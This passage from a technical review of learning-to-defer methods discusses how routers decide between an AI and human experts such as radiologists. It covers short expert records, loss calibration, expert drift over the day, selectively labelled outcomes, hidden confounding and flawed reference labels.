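Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put rules of this kind into one family. A decision-maker has a fixed set of data on $k$ options and must pick one without collecting more. Each rule picks the option with the highest value of

$$\hat a_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat a_i$ is the option's average result over $n_i$ observations. If $\alpha$ is negative, the rule is pessimistic and compares lower bounds. If $\alpha$ is zero, it compares raw averages, and if $\alpha$ is positive, it is optimistic and compares upper bounds. When all the $n_i$ are equal, every rule in the family makes the same choice. Shrinkage towards the group average is outside the family, because it uses the other experts' data to estimate each expert's accuracy.

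Xiao and colleagues proved that all of these rules are nearly optimal in the worst case, as long as $\alpha$ is no larger in size than a normal confidence margin. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every average is within $\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)/n_i}$ of the truth. The chosen option can then be worse than the best by at most four such margins, one for the error in each of the two estimates and one for each adjustment. The maximum regret is therefore at most

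$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{\min_i n_i}},$$

with $\delta$ set to suit the shortest record. They also proved that no rule can guarantee regret below a constant times $1/\sqrt{\min_i n_i}$, so the whole family is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

This guarantee is weak for short records. With ten options, the bound drops below 100 percentage points only when every option has at least about 440 observations, so it rules out nothing for ten radiologists with 20 scans each. A worst-case guarantee of this sort is also no reason to prefer pessimism, since the optimistic rule has the same one.

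The rules differ more on particular problems. Pessimism does well if at least one good option has a long record. Optimism does well if every option worse than some good one has a long record, because it is then unlikely to overrate a bad one. Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule is close to the best on every problem. Their proof uses two mirror-image problems that differ in which of two options is better. A rule that leans towards one option does very well on the problem where that option is better, but no single rule can do that well on both. The ratio between the regrets grows without limit as the data increase, but in these problems both regrets also shrink towards zero, so even a huge ratio may matter little in practice.

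Pessimism has the advantage when there are many options. Suppose $m$ randomly chosen options have practically unlimited data and each of the others has a single observation. Comparing their regret bounds, Xiao and colleagues found that pessimism beats optimism with probability at least

$$1-\frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

The fraction is the chance that the $m$ well-tested options are the $m$ worst, which is the only case where optimism does better. It is one half with two options, one of them well tested, and 1 in 252 with ten options, five of them well tested. Simulations of actual regret showed the same pattern: pessimism and optimism were each best on half of the problems with two options, and as the number of options grew, pessimism soon became best on nearly all of them.

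Xiao and colleagues also looked for a criterion that would justify pessimism. They divided each problem's regret by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value if one knew which option was best. By this measure, the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal, while the neutral and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily badly. Pessimism does well because, if every option's true accuracy lies within a margin $b_i$ of its estimate, the option with the highest lower bound is worse than the best option by at most twice the best option's margin. That margin is small when the best expert has a long record, so pessimism loses little.

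The weighting penalizes pessimism less for overlooking an excellent expert with a short record, because that expert's accuracy is hard to estimate. A hospital that has just hired its best radiologist might not want to reduce the penalty for that mistake. Xiao and colleagues present the result as describing when pessimism helps.

### One human and one AI

In routing, the AI is often the only option with a long record. With ten untested experts, it is one of eleven options. Optimism about the experts then does better only if the AI is worse than all ten, which has a probability of 1/11 if the AI is equally likely to hold any rank. With one expert, the probability is 1/2.

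The argument for pessimism in a large pool therefore doesn't apply to a choice between one radiologist and an AI. The AI's accuracy is effectively known, so a pessimistic adjustment lowers only the radiologist's estimated accuracy, which favours the AI, and an optimistic one does the reverse. The hospital doesn't know which reader is more accurate, so it can't tell which adjustment would do better. It could still have reasons to prefer one, such as a credible prior or unequal penalties for wrongly choosing the radiologist and wrongly choosing the AI.

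A small winner's curse remains even with one expert. If a radiologist and the AI are equally accurate, the router defers only when the radiologist's score overstates her accuracy. On average, the chosen reader's apparent accuracy is too high by about 0.4 standard deviations, or 3.6 points with 20 scans. The hospital should expect lower accuracy than the scores suggest, but this bias doesn't justify a stricter rule for deferring.

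The assumption about ranks is also doubtful. If the hospital bought the AI because it had outperformed most radiologists elsewhere, optimism is even less likely to succeed. If these scans are difficult for the AI, optimism is more likely to succeed. Xiao and colleagues also assume that the untested options have only one observation each, and 20 scans are much more informative than one.

### When more experts make a trained router worse

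Adding experts can make a trained router worse even when it doesn't choose an expert whose record looks good by chance. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, traced this to the training loss. Mozannar and Sontag's loss divides one total among the possible labels and a single deferral option, and the standard extension adds a deferral option for every expert.

The earlier example had 20 identical scans, 16 of them normal, and an expert who read 17 correctly. The ideal shares were 43% for "normal", 11% for "cancer" and 46% for the expert. With ten such experts, the total count rises from 37 to 190, and the shares become 8.4% for "normal", 2.1% for "cancer" and 8.9% for each expert. The order is the same, so a router with unlimited data would make the same decisions. But the gap between "normal" and "cancer" shrinks from 32 points to 6, which makes it harder for a network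 trained on finite data to learn which label is right.

Liu and colleagues tested this on dog breed images with simulated experts and on two other image collections with human annotators. The table shows the percentage of answers the whole system got wrong.

| Images | Experts | Standard loss | Liu and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds (simulated experts) | 4 | 42.74 | 42.10 |
| | 20 | 48.00 | 41.32 |
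| MiceBone (human annotators) | 2 | 15.17 | 15.23 |
| | 8 | 16.72 | 13.35 |
| Chaoyang (human annotators) | 2 | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| | 8 | 3.35 | 2.04 |

Each new dog expert specialised in different breeds, so adding experts could only have improved a perfect router. But with another common loss, which trains a separate yes-or-no score for every label and expert, the error rate on dog breeds rose from 46% to 67% as experts were added.

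The remedy, PiCCE, rewards only one expert for each training example, the one the router currently rates highest among those who got it right. The total reward then stays about the same however many experts there are.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that PiCCE lowers the scores of all the other experts who were right, so one expert's small early lead can become permanent. Similarly, a few unlucky cases can permanently exclude an expert from a router that learns only from deferred cases. In a synthetic test with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that both the specialist and others could answer. A router trained with a loss that gives each expert a separate probability of being right, without making the probabilities add up to a fixed total, chose the specialist 99.4% of the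 time.

Montreuil and colleagues also tested pools of simulated experts with overlapping skills on CIFAR-10. As the pool grew from 8 to 32 experts, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 71.2% with the standard loss but stayed near 86% with PiCCE and 92% with the separate probabilities. The differences were much smaller with human annotators on the same images. Accuracy with the standard loss stayed at about 96% with 5, 10 or 20 annotators, less than one point behind the best method. The team trained only the last layer of the network in that test, so the labels were already easy to tell apart. The size of the problem depends on the task, and a hospital can check for it by comparing the router's accuracy with and without the extra experts.

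### Choosing by accuracy on the labels in doubt

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* avoids training a router. It keeps the AI's answer when the conformal set contains a single label. If the set contains several, such as "cat" and "dog", it sends the image to the expert whose past answers were most accurate when both the true label and the expert's answer were in that set.

This finds specialists whom an overall score would miss, but it leaves a much shorter record for each expert. In the tests on CIFAR10-H, a version of CIFAR-10 with human answers, each annotator had labelled 200 images, or about 20 for each label. When two labels are in doubt, the comparison therefore uses at most about 40 cases per annotator. The method chose among around 50 annotators for each image, so the optimizer's curse should be strong. If every annotator were right on 95% of such cases, about six would have a perfect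 score on 40 cases by chance, and about 30 would have one on 10 cases. The method does often produce ties, which it breaks at random or by choosing the cheapest expert.

The selection of cases adds another error. If an annotator sometimes calls a cat a frog, the calculation leaves out those mistakes when the set contains only "cat" and "dog". The annotator's accuracy will look too high unless the system requires people to choose from the labels in the set.

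The method still performed well on CIFAR10-H, reaching 99.57% accuracy, compared with 99.03% for choosing the annotator with the best overall record and 96.91% for choosing at random. These are the best results from more than 100 settings of the conformal predictor. Selecting the best setting also inflates the results, although averaging over 20 splits of the data limits this. Most annotators were very accurate, so picking a lucky one instead of the best one did little harm.

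The method was less accurate when it had fewer past answers. With about 15 or fewer per label, it did worse than sending every image to the single most accurate annotator, though that annotator could only be identified in hindsight.

On the second dataset, ImageNet16-H, annotators had only two to five answers per label. The highest accuracy was 99.40%, compared with 99.14% for the AI alone. But the system deferred only about 4 of the 200 test images, and it classified only half an image more correctly per test than the AI alone. That gain is too small to show whether the method can pick the right expert from so few answers.

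One way to make the choice more stable would be to shrink each annotator's accuracy on the labels in doubt towards that annotator's overall accuracy. Two annotators who each scored 10 out of 10 on cats and dogs are tied under the raw method. If overall accuracy is given the weight of 20 cases, the one with 95% overall accuracy would get an estimate of 0.967 and the one with 85% would get 0.90.

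## Errors in expert accuracy that a confidence interval misses

The problems with short records shrink as the records grow. A radiologist who reads 1,700 out of 2,000 test scans correctly has a 95% interval of 0.834 to 0.865 for her accuracy. If the AI is right on 80% of such scans, a router would defer to her whether it used her estimated accuracy of 0.85 or the lower bound. But the interval accounts only for chance in which scans were in the test. Her true accuracy can be well outside it if the hospital marked her answers incorrectly, if the test scans differ from the ones the router will send, or if she no longer reads as well as she did then.

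### Routers that misstate the expert's accuracy

A trained router produces its own estimate of the expert's accuracy on each case, and this can be wrong even if the expert has a long record. The training loss of Mozannar and Sontag, from 2020, has a known problem of this kind. In the earlier example of 20 identical scans, the expert read 17 correctly and the ideal share for deferral was 17/37. To turn that share into an accuracy, the router divides it by what is left for the labels:

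$$\hat a_E = \frac{s_\perp}{1-s_\perp} = \frac{17/37}{20/37} = 0.85.$$

An expert who is never wrong should get a share of exactly one half, but the network can produce a larger one. A share of 0.60, for example, gives an estimated accuracy of 150%. The formula also magnifies small errors in the share, since raising it from 0.46 to 0.50 raises the estimated accuracy from 85% to 100%.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, showed that this happens in practice, using a simulated expert who was right on 75% of the images in five of CIFAR-10's ten categories and guessed on the other five. The router estimated the expert's accuracy at above 100% for 39.4% of the test images. Such an estimate occurs when the router assigns more than half of its total probability to deferring. No label can then score higher, so the router would defer all of these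 images to an expert who was at best 75% accurate. Capping the impossible values at 100% still left an expected calibration error (the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency) of 7.6%.

Verma and Nalisnick addressed this with the one-vs-all loss, which scores each label and the expert separately. The expert's score converts directly into a probability between 0 and 1, and the calibration error fell to 3.0%. They also found that predicted error rates were much closer to the true ones on skin lesions, with a simulated expert who was right 74% of the time. They warn that one-vs-all training may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare, and cancer screening often has both problems.

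Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the fault to the way the original loss treats deferral as one more label. The label probabilities must add up to one, but the expert's accuracy is a separate quantity that can be anything from 0 to 1. They proved that any loss of the same form that treats all the options symmetrically has this problem, whether or not it uses the softmax function to turn scores into probabilities.

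Their asymmetric softmax calculates the label probabilities from the label scores alone. Write $e_k$ for the exponential of label $k$'s score and $e_\perp$ for that of the deferral score. The expert's estimated accuracy is

$$\hat a_E = \frac{e_\perp}{e_\perp + \sum_k e_k - \max_k e_k}.$$

For the 20 scans, the values are 0.80 for "normal", 0.20 for "cancer" and 1.13 for deferral. These give label probabilities of 80% and 20% and an estimated expert accuracy of 1.13/(0.20 + 1.13), or 85%. The estimate can't go above 100%, and it exceeds the top label's probability exactly when deferral has the highest value.

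The table shows results on photographs in 100 categories, with a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time in 60 of them.

| Training loss | Errors | Share of images deferred | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 18.7% | 59.7% | 11.1% |
| One-vs-all | 19.6% | 29.6% | 7.3% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 19.3% | 15.3% | 6.0% |

The differences in errors are within the noise, but the original loss deferred about four times as many images as the asymmetric one. If the measured difference is real, the original loss's 44 extra deferrals per hundred images prevented 0.6 errors. That would be worthwhile only if a deferral cost less than about 1.4% as much as an error, or €14 at the earlier price of €1,000 per error.

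This kind of error therefore causes over-deferral. More data does help, since all three losses lead to the ideal rule with unlimited data. A hospital can check any router by comparing its predicted probabilities that the expert is right with how often the expert was right on held-out cases. The repairs reduce the error but don't remove it, since Cao and colleagues measured a calibration error of 8.1% with the asymmetric loss, compared with 22.9% for the original, on another image collection with expert answers from human annotators.

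### What only the expert knows

A perfectly calibrated router can still send cases to the expert that should go to the AI, or the reverse. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe a router as sorting cases into groups and giving every case in a group the same estimate of the expert's accuracy. The router is calibrated if each estimate equals the expert's true average accuracy in that group. Theorem 4.1 states that, when the expert and the AI are never exactly tied, a calibrated router makes as few errors as possible if and only if no group mixes cases that should go to the expert with cases that should stay with the AI.

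If the router can distinguish those cases, more data lets it split the group. But an expert with many narrow specialities requires many narrow groups, each with few records of the expert's past decisions. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a router with this much information about when the expert is right might make the expert unnecessary.

Corollary 4.2 covers an expert who has information that the router lacks, so the router can act only on the expert's average accuracy. Routing by that average is worse than the best possible routing unless the expert is always more accurate than the AI, or always less accurate, whatever the hidden information is.

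Suppose two patients have scans and records that look identical to the router. The radiologist remembers one of them from an earlier visit and knows that a suspicious-looking mark is an old scar, but she knows nothing extra about the other.

| | Radiologist's accuracy | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient she remembers | 98% | 80% |
| Patient she doesn't | 60% | 80% |
| Average available to the router | 79% | 80% |

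The router gives both scans to the AI, which reads 80% of such scans correctly. If the router sent her only the scans of patients she remembers, 89% of all these scans would be read correctly. A record of 10,000 scans would put her average accuracy between 78.2% and 79.8%, which is below the AI's 80%, so the larger record would reinforce the router's policy of never deferring these scans to her.

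Hidden information can also cause over-deferral. If she were right on 68% of the patients she doesn't remember, her average would be 83% and the router would send her both groups. There would be 12 fewer correct readings per hundred patients she doesn't remember. The router makes no mistake in either case by the definition of regret used so far, because it follows the ideal rule for the features it has.

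More data of the same kind doesn't help, but a new type might. The hospital could record whether the radiologist has seen the patient before. It could also combine the radiologist's answer with the AI's on every scan, which Nalisnick and colleagues consider a much easier way to use hidden information. But this takes up the radiologist's time, and it can produce too much confidence when she has no hidden information. Suppose the AI gives an 80% chance that a scan is normal, which is correct given everything in the image. A radiologist who is right on 85% of both normal and abnormal scans calls the same image normal. The usual formula treats the two opinions as separate evidence and raises the chance to 96%, but if she used nothing that the AI hadn't already used, the chance is still 80%.

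### Accuracy that changes during the day

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, studied experts whose accuracy changes while they work. They cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Specificity is measured only on women without cancer, so part of the fall could have happened because the radiologists became more willing to recall women, which might also catch more cancers.

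If an AI has a specificity of 80%, the radiologists do better than the AI early in the morning and worse later. Even with thousands of readings and a very narrow confidence interval, a hospital that tested them only in the early morning would recall about eight more healthy women per hundred by deferring to them in the late morning than if it used the AI. If it pooled equal numbers of readings from both times, it would get an average specificity of 77.2% and never defer to them, even in the early morning.

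Mou and colleagues built a router with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier cases forward. For each new case, the network receives the case's features and whether the expert was right on the last deferred case. They compared this router with an ordinary one that ignores time, and with a simpler version that learns a separate deferral score for each position in the working session. Unlike the fatigue model of Zhang and colleagues, in which deferred cases tire the expert, the recurrent router doesn't assume a particular curve for how the expert's accuracy changes over time.

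The main test used CIFAR-10 photographs and simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse, one had a brief lapse, and one declined more gently. The recurrent router raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. The gains were similar in a replay of the annotators' real answers, although the smallest could not be distinguished from chance.

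Of 2,571 people who each labelled 200 images, only 18 became more than ten points less accurate between the first and second half, and the team chose these three annotators from those 18. Another test used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist whose accuracy followed the pattern of a study of residents over the working week. Tracking an expert helps only if their accuracy crosses the AI's at some point. At its realistic size, the drift was too small to change who should read the X-rays, so the team amplified it. With the amplified drift, the system's AUROC (the chance that it ranks an X-ray with a given finding above one without it) rose from 0.79 to 0.84.

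Feedback on whether the expert was right also helped the router less than its design suggests. Withholding all of it reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points, because each expert followed the same curve in training and testing, so the router could already infer their accuracy from the position in the session. The feedback mattered more when an expert had an unexpected lapse, raising accuracy by up to 0.58 points for the annotator who got much worse. A hospital that doesn't already know how its radiologists' accuracy changes over the day would have to rely on this weaker signal, which it would get only for deferred cases. Mou and colleagues therefore suggest occasionally deferring to a tired expert to check whether they have recovered.

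Slower changes cause similar errors. Suppose an expert was right on 90% of cases until last spring and has been right on 75% since then. A record of 1,000 cases, 800 of them from before the change, gives an accuracy of 87% and an interval of 84.8% to 88.9%. The last 200 cases alone give 75% and an interval of 68.6% to 80.5%. If the AI is right on 80% of cases, using the full record leads to over-deferral to the expert under both the point estimate and the lower bound. If the expert had improved instead, old cases would lead to under-deferral. More data helps only if it is recent, so the hospital has to accept a wider interval to keep its estimate current.

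### Records of selected cases

Experts rarely see a random sample of cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes fraud teams in which the AI handles most purchases and analysts review perhaps the hardest 5%. If the router's inputs don't capture what made those purchases hard, it will underestimate the analysts' accuracy on the rest and send them too few cases. Testing analysts only on clear textbook cases has the opposite effect, so the router overestimates their accuracy and sends them too many. Shen's thresholds had a similar problem on the AI's side and failed when applied to a different set of questions.

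A common response to missing data is to train a model of the analysts on the purchases they reviewed and use it to predict their answers for the rest. Leitão and colleagues object that this fails when the reviewed and unreviewed purchases differ, as they do whenever a system chooses which ones analysts see. They also point out that learning to defer needs the human's answer on every training case. A router that sends only some cases to humans therefore can't supply the data to train its replacement.

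Sometimes the expert's decision also determines whether anyone learns the right answer. Suppose an analyst reviews 1,000 applications for bank accounts, rejects 300 and approves 700, and 35 of the approved applications turn out to be fraudulent. Nobody finds out what the 300 rejected applicants would have done. The analyst's accuracy is 66.5% if all 300 were honest and 96.5% if all 300 were fraudsters. As with the scans that nobody followed up, more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range.

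*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that nobody can measure the accuracy of humans or machines on unlabelled cases. Experts always decide against some kinds of people, so those people never get labels, and a model can only extrapolate to them from others. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a range of possible values, as in the bank example, when the decision-maker used private information. To get a single value, it assumes that labels are missing at random among cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. An analyst who rejects applicants for unrecorded reasons violates the first assumption.

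Another approach uses agreement among experts in place of the missing answers. In simulations, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that combining this agreement with the observed outcomes worked best in every case except the method's known failure mode. The approach requires experts to be right when they agree, and their agreement is no evidence against a bias they all share.

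### Unrecorded reasons for past decisions

When the decision is whether to treat a patient, past records can also mislead because doctors had reasons they didn't write down. If they gave a drug mostly to frail patients and nobody recorded frailty, the drug will look worse than it is. Frailty is a hidden confounder here, an unrecorded factor that affected both the decision and the outcome. Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024) trained a router on costs that allow for a limited amount of hidden confounding in *When to Act and When to Ask*. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*.

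Their method starts with an assumed limit, $\Lambda$, on how strongly the hidden factor affected past treatment. The true odds that a patient got the treatment can differ from the odds based on recorded features by at most a factor of $\Lambda$. If half of the patients with the same recorded features got the drug and $\Lambda$ is 3, each patient's true chance of getting it was between 25% and 75%. From this limit and the recorded outcomes, the method calculates a range for each treatment's average outcome, from worst to best. It then trains the router to favour deferral more when the two treatments' ranges overlap more.

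In their example, higher outcomes are better, and the range is 5 to 15 without the treatment and 8 to 18 with it. The ranges overlap for 7 of the 13 units they span, so the target for deferral is 0.54. The targets based on the midpoints of the ranges are 0.39 for no treatment and 0.61 for treatment. The router picks the option with the highest value, so a router that matched these targets exactly would give the treatment without asking the doctor, even though the ranges overlap for more than half of the span.

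On simulated data, the method had lower regret than the main alternatives at nearly every assumed level of confounding, $\Lambda$. But real data can't reveal $\Lambda$, so a hospital has to choose it. A larger value widens the ranges and generally leads to more deferral, while more data only makes their endpoints more precise. The overlap between the ranges measures doubt about the treatment, not the doctor's skill, so deferral helps only if the doctor has the missing information and uses it well.

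### Reference labels that are human judgments

Scoring a radiologist requires deciding what each scan really shows. A panel of other radiologists often makes that decision, and they may have the same blind spots. Suppose a panel is wrong on 10 out of every 100 yes-or-no scans, and that the radiologist makes most of the same mistakes while the AI makes few of them.

| Per 100 scans | Radiologist | AI |
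|---|---|---|
| Right, and the panel is right | 76 | 74 |
| Right, but the panel is wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong, and the panel is wrong too | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong, but the panel is right | 14 | 16 |
| True accuracy | 78% | 82% |
| Accuracy measured against the panel | 84% | 76% |

The AI is four points more accurate than the radiologist but appears eight points less accurate. With 2,000 scans, the radiologist's interval is 0.823 to 0.855 and the AI's is 0.741 to 0.778. Her lower bound is above the AI's upper bound, so even the strictest of the conservative rules would route the scans away from the AI. The error could instead favour the AI if it had been trained on the panel's labels and had learned the panel's mistakes.

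Waiting for the real outcome doesn't always solve the problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that past human decisions can change the outcomes used as labels, while many prediction methods assume that they don't. If a social worker correctly identifies a child at risk and the family gets help, the record may show that the child came to no harm. The correct decision then looks like a false alarm, and a router trained on such records would defer to social workers too little. Collecting more of the same labels repeats these errors, so the hospital or agency needs a better reference, such as biopsies for the scans.

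### Whether a wider margin is enough

A defender of conservative bounds could reply that these errors are why a router should leave a safety margin. For example, the radiologist from the start of this section scored 85%, but the test scans might have been easier than the ones the router will send her. If she is right on 76% of those harder scans and the AI is right on 80%, deferring to her loses four correct answers per hundred scans.

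| Test scans | 95% interval around 0.85 | Point-estimate rule | Lower-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.640 to 0.948 | Defers | Keeps the scan with the AI |
| 200 | 0.794 to 0.893 | Defers | Keeps the scan with the AI |
| 2,000 | 0.834 to 0.865 | Defers | Defers |
| 20,000 | 0.845 to 0.855 | Defers | Defers |

The point-estimate rule makes the wrong routing decision however long the record is. The lower-bound rule makes the right one while the record is short, because its margin for sampling error happens to exceed the bias. As the record grows, that margin shrinks until it no longer covers the bias, and the lower-bound rule becomes wrong too. Raising the confidence level barely helps. With 2,000 test scans, the hospital would need a level above 99.99999% to bring the lower bound below 0.80.

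A fixed allowance is better because it doesn't shrink. Subtracting another ten points from the lower bound would keep these scans with the AI no matter how long the record was. But it would also give the AI scans that could have gone to a radiologist who scored 89% on 2,000 properly chosen scans, losing nine correct answers per hundred.

Any such allowance also assumes that the test overstates the expert's accuracy. If the test scans were harder than usual, a radiologist who is right on 85% of ordinary scans might score 76%, with an interval of 0.741 to 0.778. Both rules would then wrongly leave the scans with the AI, and a wider margin would favor the AI even more. Similarly, *Should They Shoot?* (2026) points out that when there is a hidden confounder, the standard methods for estimating treatment effects all learn the same biased value and cannot correct its sign.

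Extra deferral can help if the hospital picks the additional scans at random from current cases. In the example with the easy test, 200 such scans would give a score of about 76%, almost three standard errors below the old score of 85%. That gap is a strong sign that the old test was unrepresentative. The hospital has to compare the two scores, because pooling them would give 84% and hide the problem. Random deferral can reveal selection and drift, but not a flaw in the reference labels if the same panel marks the new scans.

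A router that uses the whole range of possible accuracies has to include possible bias in that range. Suppose the hospital thinks the radiologist's 85% score could be off by up to ten percentage points in either direction, with every value equally likely. Her expected accuracy is still 85%, so the router still defers to her. But there is a one in four chance that she is worse than the AI, and finding out whether she is would save up to about 62 errors over the next 10,000 scans. At €20 a reading, testing her on 200 fresh scans would cost the equivalent of four errors, so the check is probably worthwhile. If sampling error were the only uncertainty, her record of 2,000 scans would make further testing seem pointless. The ten-point limit is the hospital's own guess, and another 2,000 scans from the same test wouldn't improve it.
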